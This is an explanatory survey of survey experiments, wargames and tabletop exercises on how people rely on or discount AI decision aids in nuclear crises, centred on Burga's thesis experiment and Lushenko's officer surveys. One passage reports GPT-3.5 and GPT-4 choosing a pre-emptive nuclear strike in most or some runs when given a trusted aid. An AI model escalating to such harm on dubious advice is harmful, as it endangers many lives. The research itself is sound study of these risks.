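# Survey experiments and wargames on AI decision aids in nuclear crises

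## What the experiments test and how they work

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person a warning, an estimate or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Military sources often call it a decision-support system. In a nuclear crisis, the person might be a duty officer assessing a possible missile launch, an adviser judging what an adversary intends, or a head of state with minutes to respond. In a small number of studies, researchers put people in simulated versions of these situations, give some of them advice from an AI system, and record whether they follow it, discount it or act much as they would have without it.

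Few studies combine an AI aid with a nuclear scenario. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related studies, such as those of conventional military crises with an AI adviser or nuclear crises without one. Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to nuclear crises with AI aids.

### From sensor to decision

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links and procedures a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cites estimates that the American version comprises more than 200 separate systems. Its description lets readers follow a single warning through the system.

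Suppose a satellite's infrared sensor detects heat that could come from a rocket engine. The satellite sends the data to a processing centre, where software compares the signal with the known signatures of a missile launch and with preset thresholds. The US system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor detect the threat, so a ground radar or an aircraft must also detect the object. The alert goes over secure channels to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials check it against further sources. Decision-support software combines the sensor tracks with intelligence reports and lists possible responses. The president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, chooses one of these responses or waits.

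The retired US Air Force general John Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state would have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, but days or weeks in some other crises.

An AI aid could enter this sequence at the warning, the assessment or the choice. For the warning, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives the example of machine-learning software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, which should reduce false tracks. At the assessment, an aid would estimate the risk, for example a 70 percent chance that the attack is real. At the choice, it would recommend an action, such as putting bombers on alert while waiting for radar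 to confirm the launch.

These outputs differ in how easily a person can check them. A second sensor can confirm or contradict a warning, but no instrument can do the same for an estimate of what an adversary intends. Agahi points out that AI systems may lack the political and military context needed to tell a launch from a genuine threat. A recommendation also includes a judgement about which risks are worth taking, so a leader can accept every fact behind it and still reject it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, whose presenters worried more about outputs that support a rapid decision and leave no time for checking than about outputs that humans have time to validate. A finding about how people treat a warning may therefore not hold for a recommendation.

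### What is publicly known about AI in NC3

Much of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is secret, and open sources appear to contradict each other. Participants in a February 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that parts of the US system already used AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into its formal decision procedures.

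The gap probably comes mostly from different definitions of AI. The workshop report refers largely to "classic" AI, which applies rules that programmers wrote in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) likewise describes missile-warning systems that use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. It also describes Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. Shanahan seems to mean newer systems, including large language models (LLMs), which train on text and answer in text. The workshop participants could not tell whether the United States was considering those for NC3.

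In 2026, AI appears to be entering nuclear operations slowly. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work continued, for example on NC3 cybersecurity. Agahi, writing in November, describes early-warning systems as semi-automated and still dependent on human operators to interpret incoming data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has begun, but they infer this from official statements and from AI companies' partnerships with the US nuclear laboratories.

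Shanahan warns that AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence analysis or conventional command, could also shape what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowing it. Experiments that tell participants "an AI system estimates the following" do not capture this influence, because they test how people treat advice labelled as AI. A real leader might see the same estimate in a briefing with no label.

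### What pledges of human control leave open

In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom make a broader promise of human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In 2025 US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, similarly promised to keep a human "in the loop". According to the workshop participants, Russia is the only one of the five long-established nuclear powers that has made no such statement.

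The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that integrate AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

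Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a looser understanding in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, a principle not specific to nuclear weapons (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen observed that neither side had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own but have made no formal commitments to renounce one (*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

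Suppose every state keeps these promises, and two leaders each receive an AI estimate that a missile attack is almost certainly under way. One orders a launch based on the estimate alone, while the other dismisses it unread because it came from a computer. Both have kept human control over the decision in the sense of the 2024 affirmation, but either could be making a terrible mistake. The French and British wording helps a little because it also covers the actions that inform a decision, but an officer who passes on a machine's estimate without questioning it is still, in some sense, involved.

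The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, makes the same point about leaders who rely on AI-generated assessments, or who have to because AI has sped up events beyond what unaided people can follow. It is unclear what meaningful control would mean in either case. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, told a Washington audience that the most consequential risks may come from AI's influence on what commanders believe rather than from giving it authority over weapons. How people respond to such influence is an empirical question. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop generally agreed that it needs more psychological research, including on how people react to different framings and styles of information with and without AI analysis.

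### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on the system's wrong advice, as when an officer reports an attack because the software flagged a flock of birds. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an officer overlooks a suspicious radar track that the software didn't flag.

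Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would lead to a better result. In a nuclear crisis, this can mean ignoring an alarm, which errs on the side of caution. But it can also move an officer closer to war, if the officer overrules an aid's correct advice that an alarm is false.

Both definitions depend on how much reliance a system's accuracy warrants, which is easy to misjudge. Suppose an aid flags 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events, and one event in a thousand is a real attack. Among 100,000 events, the aid would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9 percent, would be correct. Someone who treats an alert as 99 percent certain is therefore over-relying on the aid, but ignoring the alert would waste useful information, because it raises the chance of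 an attack about ninetyfold.

Researchers can tell whether people relied on the advice too much or too little only if they have fixed the truth in advance, for example by deciding whether the missiles are real. Many crisis questions, such as whether to retaliate after a limited strike, have no agreed right answer. On such questions, a study can show that people moved towards the advice, but not that they moved too far.

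### Why researchers simulate, and how

Researchers simulate nuclear crises because they have almost nothing else to study. States have used nuclear weapons in war only in August 1945, before missile-warning systems existed. Since then there have been a handful of known false alarms, several of them caused by technical failures. In the most famous, in September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer report of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it false. This single case can't show whether another officer would have done the same, or whether Petrov would have believed a human observer. There is also no publicly known case of a leader taking advice from a modern AI system in a nuclear crisis.

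The cheapest method is the survey experiment, a questionnaire whose respondents randomly receive different versions of a scenario. The treatment group might read that an AI system estimates a high chance of attack, while the control group reads the same story without the estimate. Because assignment is random, the groups should on average be alike in age, politics and appetite for risk. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the version each group read.

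Studies of "the effect of AI" can measure different things, depending on what the control group reads. If the control group receives no estimate, the comparison captures the whole effect of the advice, including the information in it. If it receives the same estimate from a human analyst, the comparison shows only the effect of the estimate coming from a machine.

Sample size determines how small an effect a study can detect. If about half the people in each group choose to strike, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two groups of *n* people is roughly 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). That is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 people per group, 14 with 100, and 28 with 25. The largest of these studies would detect a true effect of ten points, but the others could easily miss it, so a small study that finds no difference may have missed one. The problem is worst with elite samples,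 because the officials, legislators, officers or security experts who make them up are few and busy.

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions that have consequences within the game, usually over several moves. For example, a team that raises its alert level on the first move may face a frightened adversary on the second. Some researchers argue that these consequences make wargames better than surveys at predicting behaviour. Organisers can also randomly assign which games get the AI aid. If every game gets it, they learn what players did with the aid but not what those players would have done without it. Sample sizes are also easier to overstate than in a survey. Because team members argue with and persuade one another, ten teams of six that each reach a joint decision provide closer to ten observations than to sixty.

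A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion of a scenario, usually without random assignment or a control group. The Institute for Security and Technology used scenario-driven exercises at a workshop on AI in NC3 in April 2025. The format helps participants explain their reasoning. For example, a former officer can object that the procedure would never work that way, which a questionnaire gives them little room to do. Adding participants brings in more viewpoints, but without a comparison group it does not make an estimate of the aid's effect more precise.

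Shanahan calls exercises, wargames and tabletop simulations "crucial, yet insufficient", because no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. Researchers respond by isolating a few features at a time. They can assign most of these at random, but not the participants' background. A study can recruit both civilians and officers, but if the two groups answer differently, the cause could be training, age, politics or any other difference between them.

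| Feature | Varied or measured | Example in a nuclear scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Varied | The same warning comes from an AI system or from a human analyst |
| Accuracy | Varied | The aid was right in nine of ten past tests, or in six of ten |
| Stated confidence | Varied | The aid presents its assessment as near-certain or as tentative |
| Time limit | Varied | Participants have two minutes to decide, or thirty |
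| Participants | Varied by recruitment | Members of the public, or an elite sample |
| Choice | Measured | Wait, raise the alert level or strike; also the switching rate, the share of decisions that people change after receiving advice |
| Risk estimate | Measured | How likely participants think an attack is before and after the advice, from which researchers can calculate the weight they put on it |
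| Confidence | Measured | How sure participants are of their own judgement |
| Time taken | Measured | Minutes from receiving the advice to making the choice |

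## The view that people defer to AI warnings

Some researchers expect people in a nuclear crisis to follow an AI aid even when it is wrong, and to follow it more readily the better it has worked before. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that people are slow to trust information from a machine, but become more willing to surrender their judgement to it once they believe it works. Some do so even when there is evidence that the machine is wrong in that particular case.

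People may defer to warnings partly because checking them takes effort and rarely turns up an error. An officer who has double-checked two hundred alerts and found every one correct learns that checking is a waste of time, falls out of the habit, and acts on a false alert when one comes. A less reliable aid would be safer in this one respect, because its users would keep checking. If this explanation is right, people who have seen an aid fail should defer to it less, which researchers can test.

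Nuclear warning poses a further difficulty because people learn to trust an aid during routine use but need it most in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which signs reliably precede a surprise nuclear attack, so nobody can train or test an aid on real examples, and that a state preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing to retaliate. An aid could therefore have an excellent record on routine events and still be close to guessing in a crisis, and its users would have no easy way to tell.

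Horowitz and colleagues still think that well-designed automation could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. They object to the assumption that a human with the final say will catch the machine's mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the same objection about AI in general. Pogrebna (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, considers how AI aids could bring new forms of bias into nuclear decisions.

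### The evidence from older machines

Horowitz and colleagues support this view mostly with evidence from older, rule-based automation. In flight-simulator experiments, participants with very good but imperfect automated systems tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission), and they trusted the system over their own judgement even when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger (errors of commission). A cockpit is very different from a missile-warning centre, so these findings may not apply there.

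The Patriot case is closer. At the start of the Iraq War in 2003, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final decision on whether to fire, and both times they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. US Army investigators concluded that automation bias had contributed, and described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Unlike survey participants, these were trained operators using real weapons. But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many friendly aircraft they would have shot down without the automation. Patriot crews also have a strong reason to shoot when in doubt, because a missile they wrongly ignore may hit them, whereas a nuclear commander has a much stronger reason to wait.

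Horowitz and colleagues also describe a Soviet program called VRYAN, which did deal with nuclear war. The KGB developed it to compare American and Soviet strength and to notify leaders when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched what the leadership already feared, and the program's assessments then reinforced the fear. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to believe quantitative analysis than other kinds. Horowitz and colleagues call this a precursor to automation bias. It is weak evidence of deference, though, because the leaders already believed what the program calculated and might have accepted the same estimate from anyone.

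Stanislav Petrov's dismissal of the 1983 false alarm seems to count against deference, but the warning still seems to have changed his beliefs a great deal. The system reported the strike at its highest level of confidence, with a siren and a flashing red screen, and Petrov later said that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. That is very high for a surprise nuclear attack on an ordinary night, and presumably far above what he would have said an hour earlier. A good experiment on deference should therefore measure both what people believe after a warning and what they do.

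### Burga's experiment

Tao Burga's *AI-nuclear integration* put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. It is one of the few studies to combine an AI aid with a nuclear scenario, and tests the argument about earned trust more directly than anything above. Burga wrote it as an undergraduate thesis, probably in 2024, since it cites papers from that year. IAPS, an AI policy institute where Burga later worked, describes it as an honours thesis at Brown University.

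Each participant assessed five hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. Some indicators were reassuring ("no abnormalities") and others alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean the enemy had switched to secure channels before an attack. Participants estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, from 0 to 100 percent, and chose whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They had 105 seconds per crisis, or about four seconds per indicator if they spent all of it reading.

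Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment. They believed it came from an LLM trained further on military and nuclear-security material, but Burga had controlled the outputs. The assessment used only the same 25 indicators, which is a strength of the design. An officer in a real command centre might reasonably defer to a system because it had data that the officer had not seen. This aid had no private information, so the main reasons to prefer its assessment were its track record and the shortage of time.

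Participants trained on the first four crises, which came in random order. After each one, they learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the aid's assessments roughly matched the outcome all four times. For another, the aid failed once, giving an estimate that was plainly too high for a low-risk crisis. The third group had no aid.

In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the aid displayed a 67 percent chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Burga reports launch rates as percentages, and the group sizes below are inferred from them.

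| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | People | Difference from no aid (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid with no earlier failure | 31.4% | 11 of 35 | +23 points (5 to 41) |
| Aid with one earlier failure | 9.1% | 4 of 44 | 0 points (−12 to 13) |
| No aid | 8.8% | 3 of 34 | |

The interval in the first row comes from the standard formula for the difference between two proportions. The standard error is √(0.314 × 0.686/35 + 0.088 × 0.912/34), or about 0.092. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 18 points on either side of the observed 22.6-point difference.

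The experiment found an effect but measured its size very imprecisely. The data are compatible with an increase of 5 points, which would be worrying, and with one of 41 points, which would mean that a trusted aid could lead a large share of people to start a nuclear war. Burga's description of a more than threefold increase is accurate, but its denominator is three people, and the 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 12. If two of the eleven people who launched had waited instead, the interval for the difference would have included zero.

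Of the people who had a reliable aid, 24 did not launch. They made up more than two-thirds of the group, and they rejected a recommendation from a system that had been right every time they had used it. This result supports only the weaker claim that a minority of people defer to AI, which is still alarming if someone in that minority is on duty or in office.

Burga also gave the full survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times per condition. In the final crisis, neither model launched without an aid, but with the reliable aid GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Both models are now outdated. A newer study from King's College London, which Computer Weekly reported in 2026, tested later models in simulated nuclear crises but did not directly examine how humans rely on them.

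### From a 67 percent estimate to a launch

The people with the reliable aid also raised their own estimates of the risk, even though the aid's assessment diverged from everything they could see in the indicators. To connect belief with action, Burga fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of a launch at each level of perceived risk:

P(launch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(r − t)))

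Here *r* is the participant's estimate of the chance of attack, *k* sets the steepness of the curve, and *t* is the threshold at which launching becomes as likely as not. For the human participants, *t* was about 61 percent. The curve classified 89.2 percent of their decisions correctly, so perceived risk predicted very well who would launch.

The aid's estimate of 67 percent was only just above the 61 percent threshold. Suppose a participant would have put the risk at 20 percent from the indicators alone, and gives the aid's estimate a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The participant's new estimate is 20 + 47*w*, which reaches 61 only when *w* is about 0.87. Someone who weighted the two estimates equally would end up at 43.5 percent and would probably not launch. Even a participant who started at 40 percent would need a weight of about 0.78. On this model, a typical participant who launched had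 adopted the aid's estimate almost entirely.

The launch rate therefore probably understates how much the aid influenced people. A participant who moved from 10 to 45 percent has been badly misled but is counted as not launching. In a real crisis, that person might put forces on alert, which Burga notes could frighten the other side into doing the same. Participants could only choose to strike or not, so the experiment could not record such a smaller step.

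It also means that the 31.4 percent figure depends on the number Burga chose for the aid to display. If the aid had displayed 55 percent, participants could have believed it completely and still mostly stayed below the threshold. A display of 95 percent might have produced more launches or looked ridiculous next to calm data, and testing only one value can't show which.

The threshold describes the group, and individuals surely differed in how much risk they would tolerate. Participants gave their estimate and their decision together, so some may have decided to strike and then picked a number that justified it. Because the aid displayed a recommendation as well as an estimate, some may have followed the recommendation without thinking much about the probability. An experiment that gave one group the estimate alone would separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the estimate.

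### What an earlier failure changed

The most informative comparison in the study is between the two groups that had an aid. Both saw the same 67 percent figure and the same recommendation in the final crisis, and the only difference was whether the aid had failed once in training. Their launch rates differed by 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 40, as the argument about earned trust predicts. One earlier mistake should not have mattered so much if people simply obeyed computers, or if the 67 percent figure alone were enough to alarm them.

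Burga concludes that seeing a failure "inoculated" participants against automation bias. Comparing these participants with those who had no aid gave a p-value of 0.967, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be very common even if the two groups did not really differ. But the groups were small, and the interval of −12 to 13 points is consistent with an aid substantially raising the launch rate even after people have seen it fail.

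The aid's track record alone only partly justifies the loss of trust. An aid that is right half the time will still get four cases in a row right one time in sixteen, so a perfect score over four rounds is weak evidence of accuracy. On the simplest Bayesian estimate, someone who began with no opinion about the aid's accuracy should put the chance that it is right next time at 83 percent after four successes, or 67 percent after three successes and a failure. That drop is modest, but the launch rate fell by more than two-thirds. Horowitz and colleagues cite research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing it make a mistake, and this could be an example.

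Another possible explanation is that participants recognised the failure from training. In both training and the test, the aid gave a high estimate for a crisis that looked calm. If so, they had learned to spot one specific fault and may have been no more vigilant about others. Burga did not test an aid that had missed a real attack in training, so the experiment cannot show whether one kind of failure prepares people for a different kind.

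Burga recommends that operators of such aids experience simulated failures in training. Militaries already do something similar. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Patriot operators began to train on scenarios designed to prevent unwarranted trust in the automation after the 2003 shootdowns. The idea is inexpensive and plausible, and the experiment is a decent reason to try it, but it doesn't show that such training would solve the problem. The five crises took less than nine minutes of decision time in total, so the first failure was still fresh in participants' minds when they met the second. A warning officer might go months or years between a training exercise and a real alarm, with the aid performing well every day in between.

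Distrusting an aid can also do harm. In the final crisis the aid was wrong and the visible data were right, so every participant who ignored the aid appeared to have judged well. Burga did not test a case in which the aid correctly detected something that people had overlooked, so the results can't show whether the earlier failure made participants better at judging the aid or just less willing to listen to it. Governments may also disagree about which error to train against. Horowitz and colleagues report that US officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming attack.

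In Burga's study, participants acted on 31.4 percent of the false alarms from an aid they had never seen fail, and on 9.1 percent of those from an aid they had seen fail. Roughly, at those rates, the trusted aid would cause fewer mistaken strikes only if it produced less than about a third as many false alarms. Once users trusted the aid, a tenfold cut in false alarms would reduce mistaken strikes only about threefold, and cutting false alarms by half would lead to more mistaken strikes. The rates are too imprecise to rely on for this estimate, but they illustrate the disagreement between people who fear AI aids and people who welcome them about whether accuracy improves faster than vigilance declines.

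### How much weight the experiment can bear

The most important gap in the design is the lack of a group with a human adviser. Burga acknowledges that a credible human analyst who gave the same estimate might have swayed just as many people, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect. Without that group, the study cannot show that an AI aid is more dangerous than the human advisers leaders already have, who also make mistakes. A mistaken strike would still be equally disastrous whether the person trusted the AI because it was a machine or treated it as one more source of expert advice.

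The result also rests on a single test scenario. Random assignment balances the people in each group, but it doesn't correct for the scenario's wording, which may have made the recommendation unusually easy to believe or to dismiss. Using several scenarios, and varying the indicators and the aid's estimate separately, would have dealt with this.

Of the experiment's 113 participants, 68 percent reported no significant relevant expertise. Seven percent (about eight people) reported expertise in nuclear security and 9 percent (about ten) had a military affiliation, far too few to analyse separately. The experiment therefore mainly measures how lay people respond. There are arguments for expecting both more and less deference in a real crisis, and little evidence to decide between them. Resnick Samotin (2026), at the US Military Academy, describes existing evidence on how militaries actually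 interact with AI as limited.

The study is a student thesis, which is a reason to want a replication but not much of a reason to disbelieve the result, and Burga is open about most of the weaknesses listed here. The small sample is a more concrete problem. Statistically significant effects in small studies tend to be overestimates, because only a large observed difference can reach significance in a small sample. A replication would need about 45 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 23 points, and about 180 per group if the true difference is 10 points.

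Critics doubt that even a successful replication would reveal much about leaders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would not blindly follow an AI system against their own judgement. The Australian Army Research Centre has some evidence that people may give an AI aid's data no weight at all. Its researchers used realistic simulations instead of a questionnaire, but they studied battlefield decisions rather than nuclear ones.

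## The view that officials discount machine advice

Some researchers expect experienced officials who advise leaders in a crisis to give an AI warning less weight than the same warning from a colleague, because these officials have spent their careers learning whom to believe. They can ask a human analyst where a report came from and what would change the analyst's mind, but they often can't question a machine in the same way. If the researchers are right, the main danger may be that officials fail to act on a correct warning.

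Discounting a machine's advice is sometimes right. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, attributes Stanislav Petrov's scepticism about an alarm in 1983 to his knowledge that the Soviet warning system was new and untested. Petrov also had only one alarm to assess and some time to question it. The Center asks what he would have done if he had received dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

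How much harm an ignored warning would do depends partly on a country's forces. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) write that past failures left the Russian military worried about both missing a real attack and false alarms. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, whose commanders carry instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. An ignored warning would presumably do less damage to Britain's ability to retaliate than it would for a state with missiles at known locations on land.

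Distrust can also make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose radar data lead an official to put the chance of an attack at 80 percent. An AI aid correctly identifies the objects on the radar as debris and estimates the chance at 10 percent. If the official gives the aid's estimate a weight *w*, the official's new estimate is 80 − 70*w*. A weight of 0.5 lowers it to 45 percent, but 0.2 leaves it at 66 percent, above the 61 percent at which Burga's mostly lay participants were as likely as not to launch.

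### The 2023 tabletop exercise

The main evidence for this view in a nuclear scenario comes from a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran for the Institute for Security and Technology, with US State Department sponsorship. Players acted as national security advisers to a leader in a crisis involving four fictional countries. They first discussed whether to bring AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and how to respond if an adversary did. Later rounds covered software that merged several streams of data, an AI aid that used the merged data, attacks on that aid, and AI for choosing targets.

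Players expressed more confidence in human than in machine sources of decision support. Wehsener and colleagues describe this as perhaps their most pronounced finding about AI in NC3, but they did not establish the size of the gap, and they recommend studying it further. Their chapter on the exercise does not give the number of players or a scale for recording confidence. It also does not describe a comparison in which players received the same information from a human and from a machine. The players may have only slightly preferred human sources, or may have ignored the machines almost completely.

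A later experiment could measure the gap as a difference in weights. Suppose officials start with an estimate of 20 percent and then receive one of 80 percent. If they move to 50 percent when the new estimate comes from a human analyst and to 35 percent when it comes from an AI aid, they give the analyst a weight of 0.5 and the aid a weight of 0.25.

The players included AI researchers, policymakers and specialists in nuclear command and conflict. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different if the players had been decision-makers with little technical background. This is a serious limitation, because few heads of state or their closest advisers have a technical background, and it is unclear whether they would trust the machines more or less.

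The players gave several reasons for their preference. AI researchers questioned whether the systems in the exercise were realistic. Policymakers distrusted the systems, realistic or not, because they were hard to understand. Some players argued that officials learn how much to doubt a human source but have no similar sense for an algorithm. Several replied that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. Players also feared that an adversary had secretly corrupted the data, especially when leaders depended on a single system.

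The players also complained about a lack of comprehensive accuracy statistics, without which nobody could work out how much to rely on the systems. Their distrust may therefore have been sensible caution, so the exercise can't show that they were algorithm-averse.

Most players were fairly comfortable with CasX, a fictional algorithm for reducing casualties, but DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial. Players were also willing to leave AI systems running during a crisis to collect evidence of their accuracy, although some wanted only to test the systems, not to use them. Testing a system without using it could be hard in practice, since an adviser who has watched its estimate rise for an hour may struggle to ignore it.

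Some players worried that decision-makers would overestimate the accuracy of AI outputs, though the players themselves seemed to underestimate it. They may have been wrong about other people, or about how they would behave in a real crisis.

### Measuring trust with a conjoint experiment

Surveys measure trust in AI more precisely, but the ones described here did not put respondents in a nuclear crisis or give them advice to follow. Two of them used a conjoint design, a type of survey experiment in which researchers describe a technology as a list of features, each chosen at random, ask respondents to rate it, and repeat this with new combinations.

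Because the features vary independently, researchers can isolate the effect of one by averaging over the rest. For a feature with versions *a* and *b*:

effect of *a* compared with *b* = average rating of all descriptions with *a* − average rating of all descriptions with *b*

The average marginal component effect measures a feature's average effect across the combinations in the survey, some of which may be unrealistic.

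*Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) used this design with 1,008 members of the US public in October 2022. The experiment varied the AI's use (driving cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or moderating social media), autonomy, accuracy and regulator, giving 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations. Respondents rated their trust in each technology and their support for using it on five-point scales. Raising accuracy from 85 to 99 percent increased trust by 0.37 points. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.11 points compared with full human control.

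Kreps and colleagues use the term "trust paradox" for people's willingness to support AI that they do not trust. Support exceeded trust for all five uses, by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a fifth of a point on the original scale. The gap was statistically clear but small. It also isn't very paradoxical, because a patient can reasonably support a screening test with a high error rate if a doctor checks the results. Still, the gap means researchers cannot infer from low trust alone that people will refuse to use a machine.

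In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues looked for beliefs that might explain support and trust. A fear of missing out and a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks both appeared to matter, but transparency had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people discount machines because they can't question them, since the analysis focused on social media moderation and the researchers measured respondents' beliefs without varying them at random.

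### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, took the conjoint design to an elite sample. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals, each rated nine versions of an AI-enabled military technology. The versions differed in nine features:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose
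- precision
- autonomy
- civilian deaths
- soldiers saved
- contribution to the mission
- regulation
- which other country had adopted the technology

Lushenko converted the officers' five-point ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
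| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Under international regulation | 0.67 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The difference between maximum and moderate precision is 0.70 − 0.59 = 0.11, which matches Lushenko's regression estimate. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with shared control. The platform and the other countries using the technology made no clear difference.

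These officers did not generally distrust AI. Only one average in the table, the one for the highest number of civilian deaths, falls below the scale's midpoint of 0.5. Officers also trusted shared control more than manual operation, so they seem to have wanted the machine to play some part. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), a summary by the same author for the Brookings Institution, says that service members question the merits of human-machine teaming. That is compatible with the ratings, because 0.68 is only about 3.7 out of 5. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the results fit conditional trust better than a general tendency to discount machines.

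Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than with at most two. The officers knew these outcomes when they gave their ratings, whereas an adviser in a crisis has to decide whether to believe an aid before knowing what will follow. The officers' ratings may therefore partly reflect approval of the results rather than confidence in the machine.

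Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions, but the survey's scenario described a large war in which the US Army adopts a new technology. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards on the battlefield and in the war room, and invites researchers who disagree to test scenarios about strategic decisions. Until someone does, it remains an assumption that findings about drones or sensors also apply to an adviser's estimate of nuclear risk. The survey also did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

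A separate experiment, Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, studied something closer to an AI decision aid. Officers at the same two colleges read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read about AI without these details. Compared with the baseline group, trust in AI used for strategic decisions was 10.5 percent lower under human oversight and 18.8 percent lower under machine oversight. Both differences in average trust were statistically significant, but only the larger one remained so when Lushenko estimated the average marginal effect.

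Officers in this study also supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare that go against their own preferences. In a crisis, that sense of obligation could lead officers to relay an estimate they privately doubt.

Neither of these studies compared officers' trust in an AI system with their trust in a person. The baseline group also read about AI, and the conjoint experiment compared different versions of AI. The studies can show which systems officers trust more, but not whether officers trust a human analyst more than an equally accurate machine. The tabletop exercise addressed that question, but only qualitatively.

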